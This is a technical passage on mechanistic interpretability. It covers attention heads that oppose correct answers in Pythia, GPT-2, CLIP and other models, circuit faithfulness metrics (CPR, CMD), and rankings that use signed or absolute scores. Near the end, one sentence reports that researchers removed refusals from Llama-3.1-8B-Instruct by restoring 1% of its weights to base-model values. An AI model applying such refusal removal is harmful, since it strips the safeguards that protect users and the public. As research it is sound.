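In the 410M model on the hierarchical task, the two groups almost exactly offset each other. Removing the writers changed $R$ by −0.25 nats, removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and removing both changed it by 0.00. Ablating all 14 heads together could therefore make them appear to do nothing. Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, a gain of 34 correct answers.

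These figures are also evidence against the idea that the cancellers are counterweights to the writers. If they were, they should oppose the answer less when the writers are removed, as head 10.7 does when the name movers are removed. Removing the cancellers adds 0.29 nats when the writers are present and 0.25 nats when the writers are already gone (the shift goes from −0.25 to 0.00). In the other five combinations, the two figures also differ by less than 0.1 nats, and neither is consistently larger. The cancellers' effect therefore hardly depends on the writers, although they might be counterbalancing something else.

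### A better rule or a luckier label?

The intact models got only 54.6% to 60.8% of these two-way questions right. Random guessing would get 50%, but if one label is correct more often than the other, a model could do better by favoring that label, without learning any rule. Wang doesn't say whether the prompts balanced the two labels.

If the digits (0 to 7) and the rules were all equally likely, the four hierarchical rules would give the label A to 50%, 50%, 44% and 12.5% of pairs, so always answering B would be right 61% of the time. In the modular task, the sum would be divisible by the chosen number for 50%, 33%, 19% and 16% of pairs, so always answering "not divisible" would be right 71% of the time. A model that always gave the more common label would then be more accurate than every intact model in the study, though in one case only narrowly.

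The table gives Wang's accuracy figures, in percent, with each group of heads either set to zero or replaced by its average output on the task.

| Task and model | Intact | Cancellers zero | Cancellers average | Writers zero | Writers average | Both average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 57.6 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 59.2 |
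| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 53.6 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 31.2 | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 63.0 | 64.4 |

Some of these numbers are hard to explain without a change in how often the model gives each label. With its writers set to zero, the 1B model scored 31.2% on the modular task and 41.6% on the hierarchical task. Losing the ability to apply the rule can't by itself push accuracy on a two-way choice that far below 50%. But if the labels were unbalanced in the way just described, always giving the rarer label would score 29% and 39%, close to the observed scores.

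On the modular task, replacing the writers with their average output raised accuracy in all three models, from 54.6% to 63.4% in the 1B model, even though these heads support the right label on average. Replacing both groups raised it further, to between 64.4% and 67.4%. The models did best on this task after losing most of what these heads read from the prompt, perhaps because they fell back on the more common label. If a head counts as a fault whenever removing it raises accuracy, then the writers are faults on the modular task too.

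A shift in label preference could also produce the gains from removing cancellers. Suppose a model gives the commoner label a fraction $r$ of the time, whatever the question, and that label is right a fraction $q$ of the time. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.71$, a model that gives the more common label on an extra 10% of prompts gains about 4 percentage points of accuracy. The gains of 3.4 to 3.6 points on the modular task would therefore require switching to that label on only 8 or 9% of prompts. On the hierarchical task, where $q = 0.61$, switching on 10% of prompts adds only about 2 points, so the largest gain, 6.8 points, would require switching on about 31%.

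Label preference is a good candidate explanation for the modular gains but a weaker one for the hierarchical gains. Replacing the cancellers with their average output keeps any fixed preference they have for one label, yet this still raised hierarchical accuracy by 2.0 to 7.4 points. It changed modular accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.8 points. Without its cancellers, the 1.4B model also reached 65.4% on the hierarchical task, which is higher than it would score by always choosing the more common label. Measuring accuracy separately for prompts whose answer is A and prompts whose answer is B would largely settle the question, because a change in preference alone would raise one and lower the other.

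The smaller gains could also be due to chance. A gain of 2.4 points is a net change of 12 answers out of 500, and Wang gives no confidence intervals for accuracy. If 36 answers had changed from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The agreement across all six combinations is more convincing than any single gain.

### What the cancellers do on other tasks

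Almost all of head 11.4's direct opposition comes from the label positions in the prompt. Wang kept the head's attention weights but shuffled the vectors it read among positions, which removed 82% of its negative contribution on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular task. The head's effect therefore depends on the content it attends to, and it opposes that content. A copy-suppressing head would behave this way, but so would a head that just opposes the labels it reads. Copy suppression also requires the head to respond to an earlier component's prediction, which Wang didn't test.

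Some cancellers are different. For seven of the 27 roles, the opposition came mainly from the start-of-text marker and the separators between items, which carry no information about the rule. A fixed preference for one label would explain these more naturally.

Wang also removed the 410M model's cancellers on two word tasks, in which each prompt gave four examples of either antonyms or countries with their capitals. On capitals, removing the cancellers raised the right answer's logit by 0.14 or 0.23 nats, depending on which digit task had identified them. On antonyms, removing the modular cancellers made no clear difference, but removing the hierarchical ones lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 nats.

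That loss is more than five times the largest gain on the digit tasks. The two aren't quite comparable, because the antonym test used only the logit of the right answer, which would change if every token's logit shifted equally, even though no probability would. Still, the loss is a reason to expect that the heads are useful. Predicting antonyms is also closer than labelling pairs of digits to what Pythia learned from ordinary text. If the training argument is right, the heads should have a compensating benefit on ordinary text, but Wang did not measure the models' loss there. The hierarchical cancellers are therefore good candidates for faults when judged by success on the digit task, but there is no evidence yet that they are faults by a wider standard.

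### Balanced parentheses

*Failure by Interference* argues that language models contain sound components for closing parentheses in code, but make mistakes when faulty components outweigh them. Each prompt ends in the middle of a line, such as "print(str(str(str(123", and the model has to supply the right number of closing parentheses. Every model studied has a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so it chooses among four tokens. All seven models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were always right when the answer was one or two, but the GPT-2 models were never right when it was four.

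The study used direct logit attribution (DLA) to see which of the four tokens each head and neuron favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, head 30.0 favoured the right token almost every time in all four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96%. It was the only one of 1,024 heads to reach 70% on all four versions, and another 27 did so on exactly one.

This is good evidence that a model can contain a better answer than the one it gives. It is less clear that the other components are faulty in any strong sense. The paper calls a component sound if it selectively promotes the right token, with reasonable strength, across different versions of the task, and counts the rest as faulty. A head that handles one version well but contributes little on the others therefore counts as faulty, as does a head that promotes a wrong token.

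Neuron 19.11 in CodeLlama is an imprecise component. When its activation is positive, it raises the scores of the tokens for both three and four parentheses, and when its activation is negative, it raises the score of the token for one. This helps the model tell one from four, but it can't help much with telling three from four, so removing the neuron could hurt the model as much as it helps.

The study's remedy also kept every head in place. It ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. Suppose the reliable heads give the right token a lead of 2 over its closest rival, and everything else in the model gives the rival a lead of 3. The rival then leads by 1 overall, and doubling the reliable heads' outputs puts the right token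 ahead by 1. The result is the same whether the opposing 3 comes from a couple of harmful heads or from hundreds of components that slightly boost a more common token.

Amplification can also make useful heads look harmful. A search for the task's circuit had found further heads in GPT-2 Medium that act at earlier positions in the prompt. When the researchers amplified five of these along with the ten best heads, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%. The extra heads seem to be useful at their normal strength, so the effect of amplifying a head on accuracy is a poor measure of whether that head helps the model.

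The researchers used separate prompts for choosing heads, tuning the multiplier and testing. But within each version of the task, these prompts differ only in a three-digit number, so the test shows little about other kinds of code. The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works. The same approach raised Pythia-6.9b's multiplication accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7% but left GPT-2 XL's addition accuracy at 0%.

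Amplifying heads showed little sign of harming the three models' performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama's score went from 30.5% to 29.9% and Pythia's from 10.4% to 11.0%, each a difference of one problem, while Llama 2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 points.

### Negation

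Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) switched components off in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They tested six base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 162 questions, each in four wordings, with affirmative and negated versions (for example, the negated "An animal that is not an amphibian is a"). The models did well on the affirmative prompts but got only about half of the negated ones right. A typical mistake was completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

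Negating the prompt moved the models' logit difference towards the answer that fits the negated version on more than 95% of prompt pairs, but often not far enough to change which answer ranked first. Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in later layers was promoting words associated with the topic regardless of the negation. To test this, they restricted attention from a chosen layer to the end of the model, so that each token could attend only to itself and to the first token in the text. Inactive heads often attend this way already, so the restriction disturbs the model less than deleting the heads' outputs.

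| Model | Accuracy on affirmative prompts | Accuracy on negated prompts | Negated prompts, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The gains in the last column were not measured on held-out prompts. For each model, Zhou and colleagues tried every starting layer on the same 648 prompts and reported the best result. Each question appears in four wordings, so the prompts carry less information than 648 separate questions would. If a model tends to get all four wordings right or all four wrong, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is up to about 4 percentage points. Picking the best layer could therefore noticeably inflate Qwen2.5's gain of 7.8 points, but it is unlikely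 to explain most of Mistral's gain of 20.7.

In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, switching off attention in a small window of layers around layer 17 improved accuracy on negated prompts. Doing the same around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, and much later in the model it made little difference. So something around layer 17 causes mistakes on these prompts. But the experiments switched off whole layers of attention, so they don't establish that any single head is a fault. A layer could also contain useful heads, if removing the harmful ones helps more than losing the useful ones hurts.

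Zhou and colleagues call the responsible heads shortcut heads. The name fits, because associating "fly" with "bird" gives the right answer whenever the prompt says that the animal can fly. If affirmative descriptions are much more common than negated ones in ordinary text, as seems likely, a head that relies on this association could reduce the training loss while causing regular mistakes on negation. Switching off the late attention reduced accuracy only slightly on the affirmative prompts, because the models had nearly reached their normal accuracy by that layer. Zhou and colleagues don't report the effect on other tasks or on ordinary text, where late attention may matter more.

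They use saved versions of OLMo-2 to trace the shortcut to pre-training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early in training, then partly recovered and levelled off. This suggests that the model learned to associate topics with words before it learned to let negation override the association. It also makes guessing an unlikely explanation for the final accuracy of about 50%. The evidence is indirect because they track the model's accuracy over training, not the behaviour of its late attention layers.

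In this task, suppressing a word from the prompt can be correct. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers lowered the scores of words related to the negated concept, such as "Europeans" after "not in Europe", in over 30% of examples. In over 80%, it promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". A head that suppressed "Europe" would help on the negated prompt but score negatively on the affirmative prompts.

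### When copying is the mistake

In GPT-2, some attention heads cause errors in one task and prevent them in a closely related one. *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model had to complete texts like "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". The right answer is a word like "bad", but heads 10.1 and 10.4 push the model towards repeating "good". Head 10.1 places 54% of its attention on that word.

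The researchers then added one word to the prompt so that it ended with "is not", which made "good" the right answer. Most of the important heads changed sign. Head 10.1, which had been net-negative, still carried "good" forward, but this now supported the right answer.

The researchers could improve performance on the original prompts by multiplying what head 10.1 reads from "good" by a negative number, which makes the head push towards the opposite sentiment. This is evidence that the head was causing the mistakes, but it would be a poor general repair because the head would then push the wrong way after "not". To rewrite real sentences from film reviews, they instead amplified head 7.5, which carries the "Negative" or "Positive" label. This raised the share of rewrites that changed a sentiment classifier's prediction from under 50% to over 90%. Because the gain came from strengthening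 a helpful head, it doesn't show whether head 10.1 is faulty.

In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models demonstrations with wrong labels and found heads in the late layers that attend to those labels and copy them. Removing these "false induction heads" reduced the damage from the false demonstrations. The heads are harmful if we want the model to answer truthfully whatever the prompt contains, but copying from the demonstrations can help when they are correct.

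Wang's experiments use the opposite standard, counting an answer as right when it matches what the demonstrations imply. A head that writes against the labels in the prompt would lower accuracy on Wang's digit tasks but could raise accuracy when the labels are false. Whether the head is a fault depends on how often the model should follow those labels.

### From pruning to CLIP

Pruning researchers noticed long ago that removing a head sometimes improves a model's performance, as in the translation experiments by Michel and colleagues. They wanted to show that models have more heads than they need, and the occasional improvement was a side result.

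In *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022), Held and Yang removed attention heads to improve multilingual models, which can get worse at each language as more languages are added. They estimated each head's Shapley value for a target language and removed heads that interfered with it, which improved performance on that language. Using Shapley values makes it less likely that a head looks harmful only because of which other heads are present. But each value applies to one language, so a head that interferes with that language could be valuable for another.

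The largest recent gains come from image models. CLIP learns to match images with captions, using one transformer for images and another for text. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues turned down heads in the image transformer to improve retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. They measured retrieval by the average of three recall rates: how often the right match comes first, in the top five and in the top ten.

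They began with a small Chinese version of CLIP that has 144 heads in its image transformer. Turning down the best single head raised average recall on 1,000 validation images from 79.9% to 81.1%. They then turned down every head that had improved recall when turned down alone, which raised recall on separate test images from 81.1% to 82.6%. To find better combinations, they used either a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best sets, or gates adjusted by gradient descent. The genetic algorithm typically turned down between 28% and 40% of the heads.

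The paper's headline result is a gain of 11.1 percentage points in recall, from 42.9% to 54.0%, when the largest Chinese model finds captions for all of the roughly 20,000 images in the COCO-CN dataset. These include the 1,000 images that Lin and colleagues used to choose the heads, so the gain was not measured entirely on held-out data. The overlap can't explain most of the gain, because those images make up about 5% of the total and would have added only about 3 points even if recall on them had risen to 100%. On the separate test images, the same model improved by 6.7 points, from 80.9% to 87.6%. Recall starts much higher on the test images because the model has fewer captions to choose from, which leaves less room for improvement.

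The gains also carried over to another photo collection, Flickr30k-CNA, where the best improvement was about 9 points on the full dataset and about 3 points on the test images. The English models improved less on the MS COCO test images, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. These results are therefore better evidence of a real, reusable improvement than those of the negation study.

But the improvement didn't extend to all images. Lin and colleagues tested an English model on a benchmark that includes both photographs and images of text, computer code and calculations. With heads chosen by the genetic algorithm, the right photograph came first 77.4% of the time, up from 74.8%. On the other images, the rate fell from 17.1% to 14.6%, and for code alone it fell from 27.7% to 20.3%. At least some of the heads that were "detrimental" for photographs must have been useful for images of code.

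There is further reason to doubt that a third or more of the heads are faulty. Lin and colleagues ablate a head by reducing its attention to the image to a tenth of normal and then rescaling, so that it attends mostly to a summary token. When they tried stronger and weaker reductions, recall was highest at about a tenth and fell when they reduced attention further. If the heads' information about the image did only harm, removing more of it should have helped.

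The other reason is that using 1,000 image-caption pairs to choose which heads to turn down is itself a form of training. Lin and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs. On test images from COCO-CN, fine-tuning all the weights did better than turning heads down by 0.2 points for the small model and 2.2 for the medium one, but worse by 0.1 for the large one. Turning heads down generalised better to the other photograph collection. Both methods may be adapting the model to captioned photographs, and an improvement from fine-tuning does not prove that the original weights contained faults.

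The case that a head is faulty is stronger when we know what the head responds to. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had earlier examined heads in the last four layers of CLIP and manually removed those associated with spurious cues, features that tend to accompany the right answer without determining it. A typical example is the water behind a bird when the task is to identify the species. According to Lin and colleagues, removing these heads improved performance on a specific classification task. We can explain why relying on such a head would cause mistakes when a bird appears in an unusual place, so calling it harmful means more than that it was unhelpful on one test. The same head would still be useful for a different task, such as finding pictures of lakes.

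## Should an account of a behaviour include the components that oppose it?

Whether a component causes mistakes on a task and whether an explanation of the task should include it are separate questions. Researchers usually explain how a model does a task by finding a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. Some look for the smallest set that performs the task, and others for a set that reproduces what the full model does, including the uncertainty in its output. These aims conflict when some components oppose the right answer.

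Suppose three components contribute +5, +1 and −3 to a logit difference that would otherwise be zero. The full model has a logit difference of 3, but the two positive components alone produce 6, or 200% of the model's performance. These two components describe the model poorly even though they solve the task very well, because they make the right answer about 400 times as likely as the wrong one, while the full model makes it only about 20 times as likely.

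The same thing happens on a smaller scale in GPT-2 small. Without its two negative heads, the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences scores 4.07, 114% of the full model's 3.56.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Researchers call a circuit faithful if it accounts for the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, pointed out that the word covered both aims, and that some studies searched for circuits with one aim and scored them by the other. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore has two measures, both based on the ratio

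$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to an altered prompt. $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every component outside the circuit patched from the altered prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that matches the full model's score has $f = 1$, and the two positive components in the example have $f = 2$.

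Since $f$ depends on the size of the circuit, the benchmark combines results from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards performance on the task and has no upper limit. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at zero and penalises a circuit equally for scoring above or below the model.

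### Ranking with and without the sign

Most automated methods score every component or connection and keep those with the highest scores. Ranking by signed score puts the three components in the order +5, +1, −3, so the opposing one comes last. Ranking by absolute score gives +5, −3, +1, so the opposing one comes second.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. The original version, described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which presents a version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), explains the use of absolute scores. Ranking by signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better, but it would discard components that matter because of their negative effect.

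Absolute ranking can also add opposing components too early. If the contributions are +4, +3 and −5, the model scores 2, but a one-component circuit would contain only the −5. The table gives both measures for each ranking at equal steps in circuit size.

| Contributions | Order of inclusion | $f$ with one, two and three components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +1, −3 | Signed: +5, +1, −3 | 1.67, 2.00, 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
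| +5, +1, −3 | Absolute: +5, −3, +1 | 1.67, 0.67, 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| +4, +3, −5 | Signed: +4, +3, −5 | 2.00, 3.50, 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| +4, +3, −5 | Absolute: −5, +4, +3 | −2.50, −0.50, 1.00 | −0.83 | 1.83 |
| +4, +3, −5 | Mixed: +4, −5, +3 | 2.00, −0.50, 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the first case, each ranking scores best on the measure that matches its aim. In the second, absolute ranking scores worse on both measures, even though it correctly identifies the strongest component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a limitation of CMD, since a method that finds opposing components can score worse for including them.

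Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that ranking EAP-IG scores by absolute value could select too many negative connections. They explain that the benchmark's code ranks by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so each method is in effect submitted as two different circuits. Their remedy, which is similar to the mixed order in the table, is to reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score.

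Combined with a better procedure for assembling the circuit, the mixed ranking improved CMD slightly on four of six test sets, by at most 0.003, and worsened it by up to 0.010 on the other two.

The signs are not always reliable. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the training data, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small changed sign between samples on the Mary-and-John task, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Filtering out unreliable connections raised CPR on all six validation sets, but its effect on CMD varied widely. On the Mary-and-John task, CMD improved from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma-2 but worsened from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5. The filter also removes connections with consistently small scores, so the harm in Qwen-2.5 may not come from losing those with unstable signs.

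### A threshold on the score or on the distance

Instead of ranking connections, a method can remove them one at a time and watch what happens. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, patching each connection with its value on a corrupted prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without the connection, ACDC removes the connection permanently when

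$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and the researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. ACDC can also use a task score, removing a connection if doing so lowers the score by less than $\tau$. Removing an opposing component raises the score, so this version removes the component at any positive threshold.

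The KL version can keep an opposing component, because removing it changes the model's predictions, though the change may be small. The next table shows the effect of removing each component of the first example in turn, assuming that the right and wrong answers are the only two candidates.

| Component removed | New logit difference | Fall in task score | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
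| +5 | −2 | 5 | 1.84 |
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| −3 | 6 | −3 | 0.10 |

In a model with the same total of 3, removing a component that contributes +3 would give a divergence of 0.50, five times as much as removing one that contributes −3. The model already gives the right answer a probability of 95%, so that probability can fall much further than it can rise. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore keep the supporting component and drop an opposing one of equal strength.

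The order of the tests also matters. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC keeps the −3 component if it tests that one first. If it tests the +1 component first, it removes it. Removing the −3 then adds only 0.02 to the divergence, so ACDC removes that as well. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

On the Mary-and-John task, ACDC missed the negative name movers at higher KL thresholds. It found them at a low threshold, but also included many extra heads. It never found them when it used the logit difference as its measure, as expected from the argument about task scores.

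Basic EAP can't use KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so its gradient there is zero. EAP-IG can use it because it also takes gradients at points between the normal and corrupted runs. However, KL divergence doesn't distinguish components that push towards the right answer from those that push away from it, and *Beyond Patching* warns that EAP-IG with KL can still leave out important opposing components.

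### What the leading methods score well on

In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, EAP-IG-inputs, which interpolates between the embeddings of the two prompts, did best on average on both measures. The two circuits it produces can differ greatly, as they did on the Mary-and-John task. In Gemma-2, CMD was 0.04, so the circuits ranked by absolute score stayed close to the model's performance. CPR was 3.20, so the circuits ranked by signed score averaged more than three times the model's performance. In GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 and CPR was 1.85.

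Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the same benchmark. The strongest entry on CPR averaged the scores of four methods and raised the CPR for GPT-2 small to 2.43. Nikankin and colleagues' entry was especially strong on CMD, though it did worse than EAP-IG-inputs on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14.

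A newer method, from *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), scored about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on both measures. The largest jump on the leaderboard was in CPR, where MAttr, the method Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Matryoshka attribution*, averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They trained a ranking directly, by repeatedly choosing a random circuit size, patching everything outside the circuit and adjusting the ranking to raise the logit difference. But raising the logit difference without limit favours leaving out anything that opposes the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that $f$ can go far above 1 at some sizes, which can hide poor results at others.

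*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by comparing MAttr's published circuits with those of the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's performance. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 1.0 for MAttr and 9.1 for JuntaLearner, so their average CMDs were about 0.92 and 0.24.

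Mueller and colleagues' random circuits had CMDs of about 0.7, although they consisted of individual connections, while the circuits here consist of whole components. By this measure, the circuits that score highest for performance on the benchmark may therefore describe the model no better than random ones do.

Arora and colleagues also propose a measure based on how often the circuit favours the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. This measure ignores the size of the margin, so it doesn't penalise a circuit for being more confident than the model. In the first example, the circuits that score 3 and 6 would both get full marks.

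### What ranking by absolute effect finds

Ranking components by absolute effect should in principle find supporting and opposing ones equally well. Wang tested this on the Pythia heads that support the right label (writers) and those that oppose it (cancellers). For each model and task, Wang ranked the heads by the absolute effect of replacing them with their average output, then counted the writers and cancellers in the top 20.

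| Task family | Writers in the top 20 | Cancellers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 (4%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Modular | 16 of 27 (59%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |

The ranking selected mostly opposing heads in one family and mostly supporting heads in the other. A random choice of 20 heads from each model would include about two of the hierarchical writers and one of the modular cancellers, so the ranking was no better than chance at finding either group. A researcher who took the largest effects and ignored their signs could reach two opposite conclusions about how these models infer rules.

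Dropping the sign may not be the only reason. Each row covers three models, so it has 60 places in the rankings, of which writers and cancellers filled only 10 and 17. Wang had assigned those roles by direct effect, while the rankings used total effect, which includes how later components respond.

Those reactions can hide an important component. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. When they averaged over experiments that held various later components at their normal values, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. They attribute the name movers' low initial figure to the backups taking over. The negative heads also oppose the answer less when the name movers are gone, so ranking heads by single ablations tends to underrate any head that has a counterweight.

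A circuit can also match the model's score while omitting opposing components. If the contributions are +3, +4 and −4, the total is +3, so the first component alone gives $f = 1$. Wang's smallest model is close to this case on the hierarchical task, where the writers and cancellers offset each other on average. Zero-ablating both groups still raised accuracy from 54.6% to 57.6%, so the heads had been affecting individual answers. KL divergence, measured on each prompt before averaging, is more likely to detect such changes than comparing average scores.

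### Explanation, editing and compression

Closeness to the model is the better aim for explanation. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for describing the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour, and CPR for finding the components that promote it. In the first example, a circuit without the −3 component can explain why the model prefers the right answer, but not why it gives that answer a probability of only 95%. The explanation should also give each component's sign, since a list ranked by absolute score doesn't show which components oppose the answer.

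Which components an editor needs depends on what they want to change. Removing a behaviour requires the components that support it, and signed scores are better at finding those. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared both rankings on 15 combinations of model and task. In the table, "removal" is the share of performance lost when they patched the circuit, and "retention" is the share that remained when they patched everything else. Both measures give more weight to small circuits.

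| Scoring method | Removal, signed | Removal, absolute | Retention, signed | Retention, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each head | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

These figures don't show that signed ranking describes the model better. Both measures are capped at 1, so they don't penalise a circuit for omitting the opposing components, even if it doubles the model's score.

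An edit also has to spare other behaviour. To measure this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. When they used signed EAP-IG scores to choose heads in Qwen3-1.7B, removal worked about as well as with the strongest methods on four of five tasks. But on three tasks, it damaged other tasks more on average than the target task, because the method had mostly picked heads that many tasks share. More selective edits are possible. Arora and colleagues trained MAttr to find the weights behind refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and removed the refusals by restoring 1% of the weights to their values in the base model. They report that the model kept its capabilities.

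Someone editing a model to strengthen a behaviour would look at the components that oppose it, which are at the negative end of the signed list. A circuit chosen for high CPR leaves out most of these components.

For compression, the choice depends on how people will use the smaller model. If it only has to pick the right answer on one task, dropping opposing components may be harmless or even helpful. If its probabilities matter, they should stay close to the original model's. Suppose the model in the first example is perfectly calibrated, so that its preferred answer is right 95% of the time. Dropping the −3 component changes no answers but raises the average loss from 0.19 to 0.29 nats. This increase of 0.10 equals the KL divergence in the earlier table because the original model is perfectly calibrated.

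## Which tests separate a faulty component from a counterbalancing one?

Even a circuit that closely reproduces a model's behaviour may not show whether its opposing components are faults. The explanations for a negative score predict different experimental results, so we can test them against each other. The table leaves out the regulariser explanation because it concerns training and can't be tested by removing part of a finished model.

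| Explanation | Sign under other readouts and baselines | Loss on broad text after removal | Effect when the model is right and when it is wrong | Response when earlier parts are ablated | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Stays negative | Falls or stays the same | Causes more mistakes than it prevents | Could go either way | No benefit that makes up for the harm |
| Counterweight | Stays negative on tasks where the part it opposes is usually right | Rises | Small cost when the opposed part is right, larger saving when it is wrong | Opposes the answer less | Helps where the opposed part is often wrong |
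| Calibration effect | Negative by ablation, but direct logit attribution (DLA) can give zero | Rises | Small cost when the model is right, larger saving when it is wrong | Follows the model's overall confidence, or stays the same | Helps wherever the model would be overconfident |
| Clean-up | Changes with the tokens compared | Rises if later parts need the cleared space | No consistent difference | Writes less against what the ablated part used to write | Sign has no regular relation to the right answer |
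| Artefact | Disappears or reverses | No prediction | No stable pattern | No prediction | Doesn't recur reliably |

The standard in the fault row is average loss on broad text. Readers who care about a different measure, such as arithmetic accuracy, would need to put it in the loss column instead.

If loss rises when a component is removed, the component isn't faulty by that standard, but the rise doesn't show what the component does. Ablating earlier parts of the network can show what it responds to, but not whether the response is useful. The case for a counterweight therefore needs both results.

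The column on right and wrong answers can be misleading if the prompts are sorted by the model's actual answers. Suppose the other components always give the right answer a lead of 1, and one component adds +2 or −2 at random. The model is then wrong exactly when the component adds −2, so the component seems to support every right answer and cause every mistake, although its output is random. Sorting the prompts by the answers the model gives without the component avoids this problem.

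Counterweights and calibration effects are hard to tell apart because both reduce the loss from confident mistakes. One test is to remove the component, then divide all the logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen on separate text to minimise the loss. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of its answers. If the loss returns to its original level, a general adjustment of confidence can do everything the component did. If the loss stays higher, the component was also suppressing particular tokens. For example, after "All's fair in love and", a head that suppresses "love" can move "war" ahead of it, which changing the temperature can't do.

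### How steady is the sign?

A component can have a negative mean because it opposes the right answer slightly on every prompt or because its effect varies widely in both directions. Wang's results for Pythia-410M include both cases. On the hierarchical digit task, restoring head 11.4 moved the model away from the right answer by an average of 22.1% of the full distance, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3% to 36.7%. Restoring head 14.3 moved it away by an average of only 9.0%, but the interval was much narrower, from 7.5% to 10.5%.

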